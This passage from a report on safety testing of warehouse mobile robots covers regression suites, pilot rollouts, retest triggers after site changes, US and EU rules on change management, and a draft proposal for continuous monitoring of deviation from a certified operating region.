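| Agreement between simulation and reality | Needs a fresh sample of paired trials |
| Demand rate and handling success | Needs new trials |

A regression suite is a fixed set of scenarios that every version has to pass, including every scenario that has produced a failure so far. The tester should compare results scenario by scenario. Suppose the old version passes 970 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 980. The new version might have fixed 18 failures and introduced 8. If those 8 involve kneeling workers, the higher total doesn't justify accepting the new version.

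Like held-out objects, these scenarios are no longer a good test of general performance once the supplier has seen the results. The tester therefore also needs fresh scenarios for each version, drawn at random from the agreed operating domain, and can add them to the regression suite after use. Twelve updates a year require twelve fresh sets, which is a reason to update less often.

The next step is a short pilot on some of the robots while the others keep the old version. Running both versions in the same area on the same days keeps the buyer from mistaking a quiet week for an improvement. Ten robots take about 15 days to complete 2,000 robot-hours, so with monthly updates, the robots would spend about half of each month in the pilot. Quarterly updates would leave more time in service after each test. The supplier should keep the last accepted version ready so that the buyer can return to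 it within minutes.

### When the site changes

An unchanged policy needs retesting if its surroundings change enough.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New or moved racks | Blind corners, the scanner's view, the mix of encounters |
| Heavier, taller or wider loads | Braking, tipping, the width of the protective field, drops |
| A new sensor or camera mounting | Detection and all driving or handling trials that use it |
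| More robots | Response delays and deadlocks |
| Many new workers | Encounters, near misses and interventions |
| A new site | Braking on its floor, local hazards, and the pilot from the first stage |

R15.08 Part 3, the American standard for companies that use mobile robots, is similarly broad. It was published on 23 April, according to A3 (2026), and its scope includes management of change for both the robot application and its "current operating environment" (ANSI, *Industrial Mobile Robots*, 2026). Moving a rack is therefore a change to manage, even if nobody touches the robot. The buyer can name one person who must approve changes to the layout, loads, staffing and software before they happen.

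The EU's rule on substantial modification is much narrower. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as a guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes such a change in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties for what they changed. This could apply to a buyer who retrains the policy on its own data. An update that doubles the demand rate but needs no new protective device would probably fall outside the definition, as would one the manufacturer had planned. The buyer should therefore put its own retest triggers in the contract rather than rely on the legal definition.

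Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose replacing occasional recertification with continuous measurement. The conditions and behaviour that the tests covered form a certified region B, and the deviation is the distance from the robot's current state S to the nearest point of B, which is zero when S is inside B. If the model or its performance moves too far outside B, the operator restricts the robot or has it tested again. If the site has drifted, B is no longer a suitable reference, so Eide and Holt call for recertification or a revised operating domain. In the invented warehouse, a rise in the share of encounters at blind corners from 10% to 22% would require one of these even if the policy handled each encounter as well as before.

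They also set a single bad reading aside until a second one or a check of its source confirms it. If the permitted scope depended on the worst reading ever recorded, sensor errors would eventually shrink it to almost nothing. A detected collision still stops the robot at once. If a confirmed failure leads to recertification, the new tests must include that failure as a scenario.

The proposal is a draft from a company, Wybe Labs, and includes no field data showing that the method catches dangerous changes in time. Eide and Holt acknowledge that no single number can measure the distance in practice, so operators would have to monitor several substitutes, such as demand rates and sensor statistics. Operators can detect a change this way within days, but only in something they chose to measure. In the bottling warehouse, a monitor of collisions and failed stops could have shown no deviation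 until the day the forks came down.
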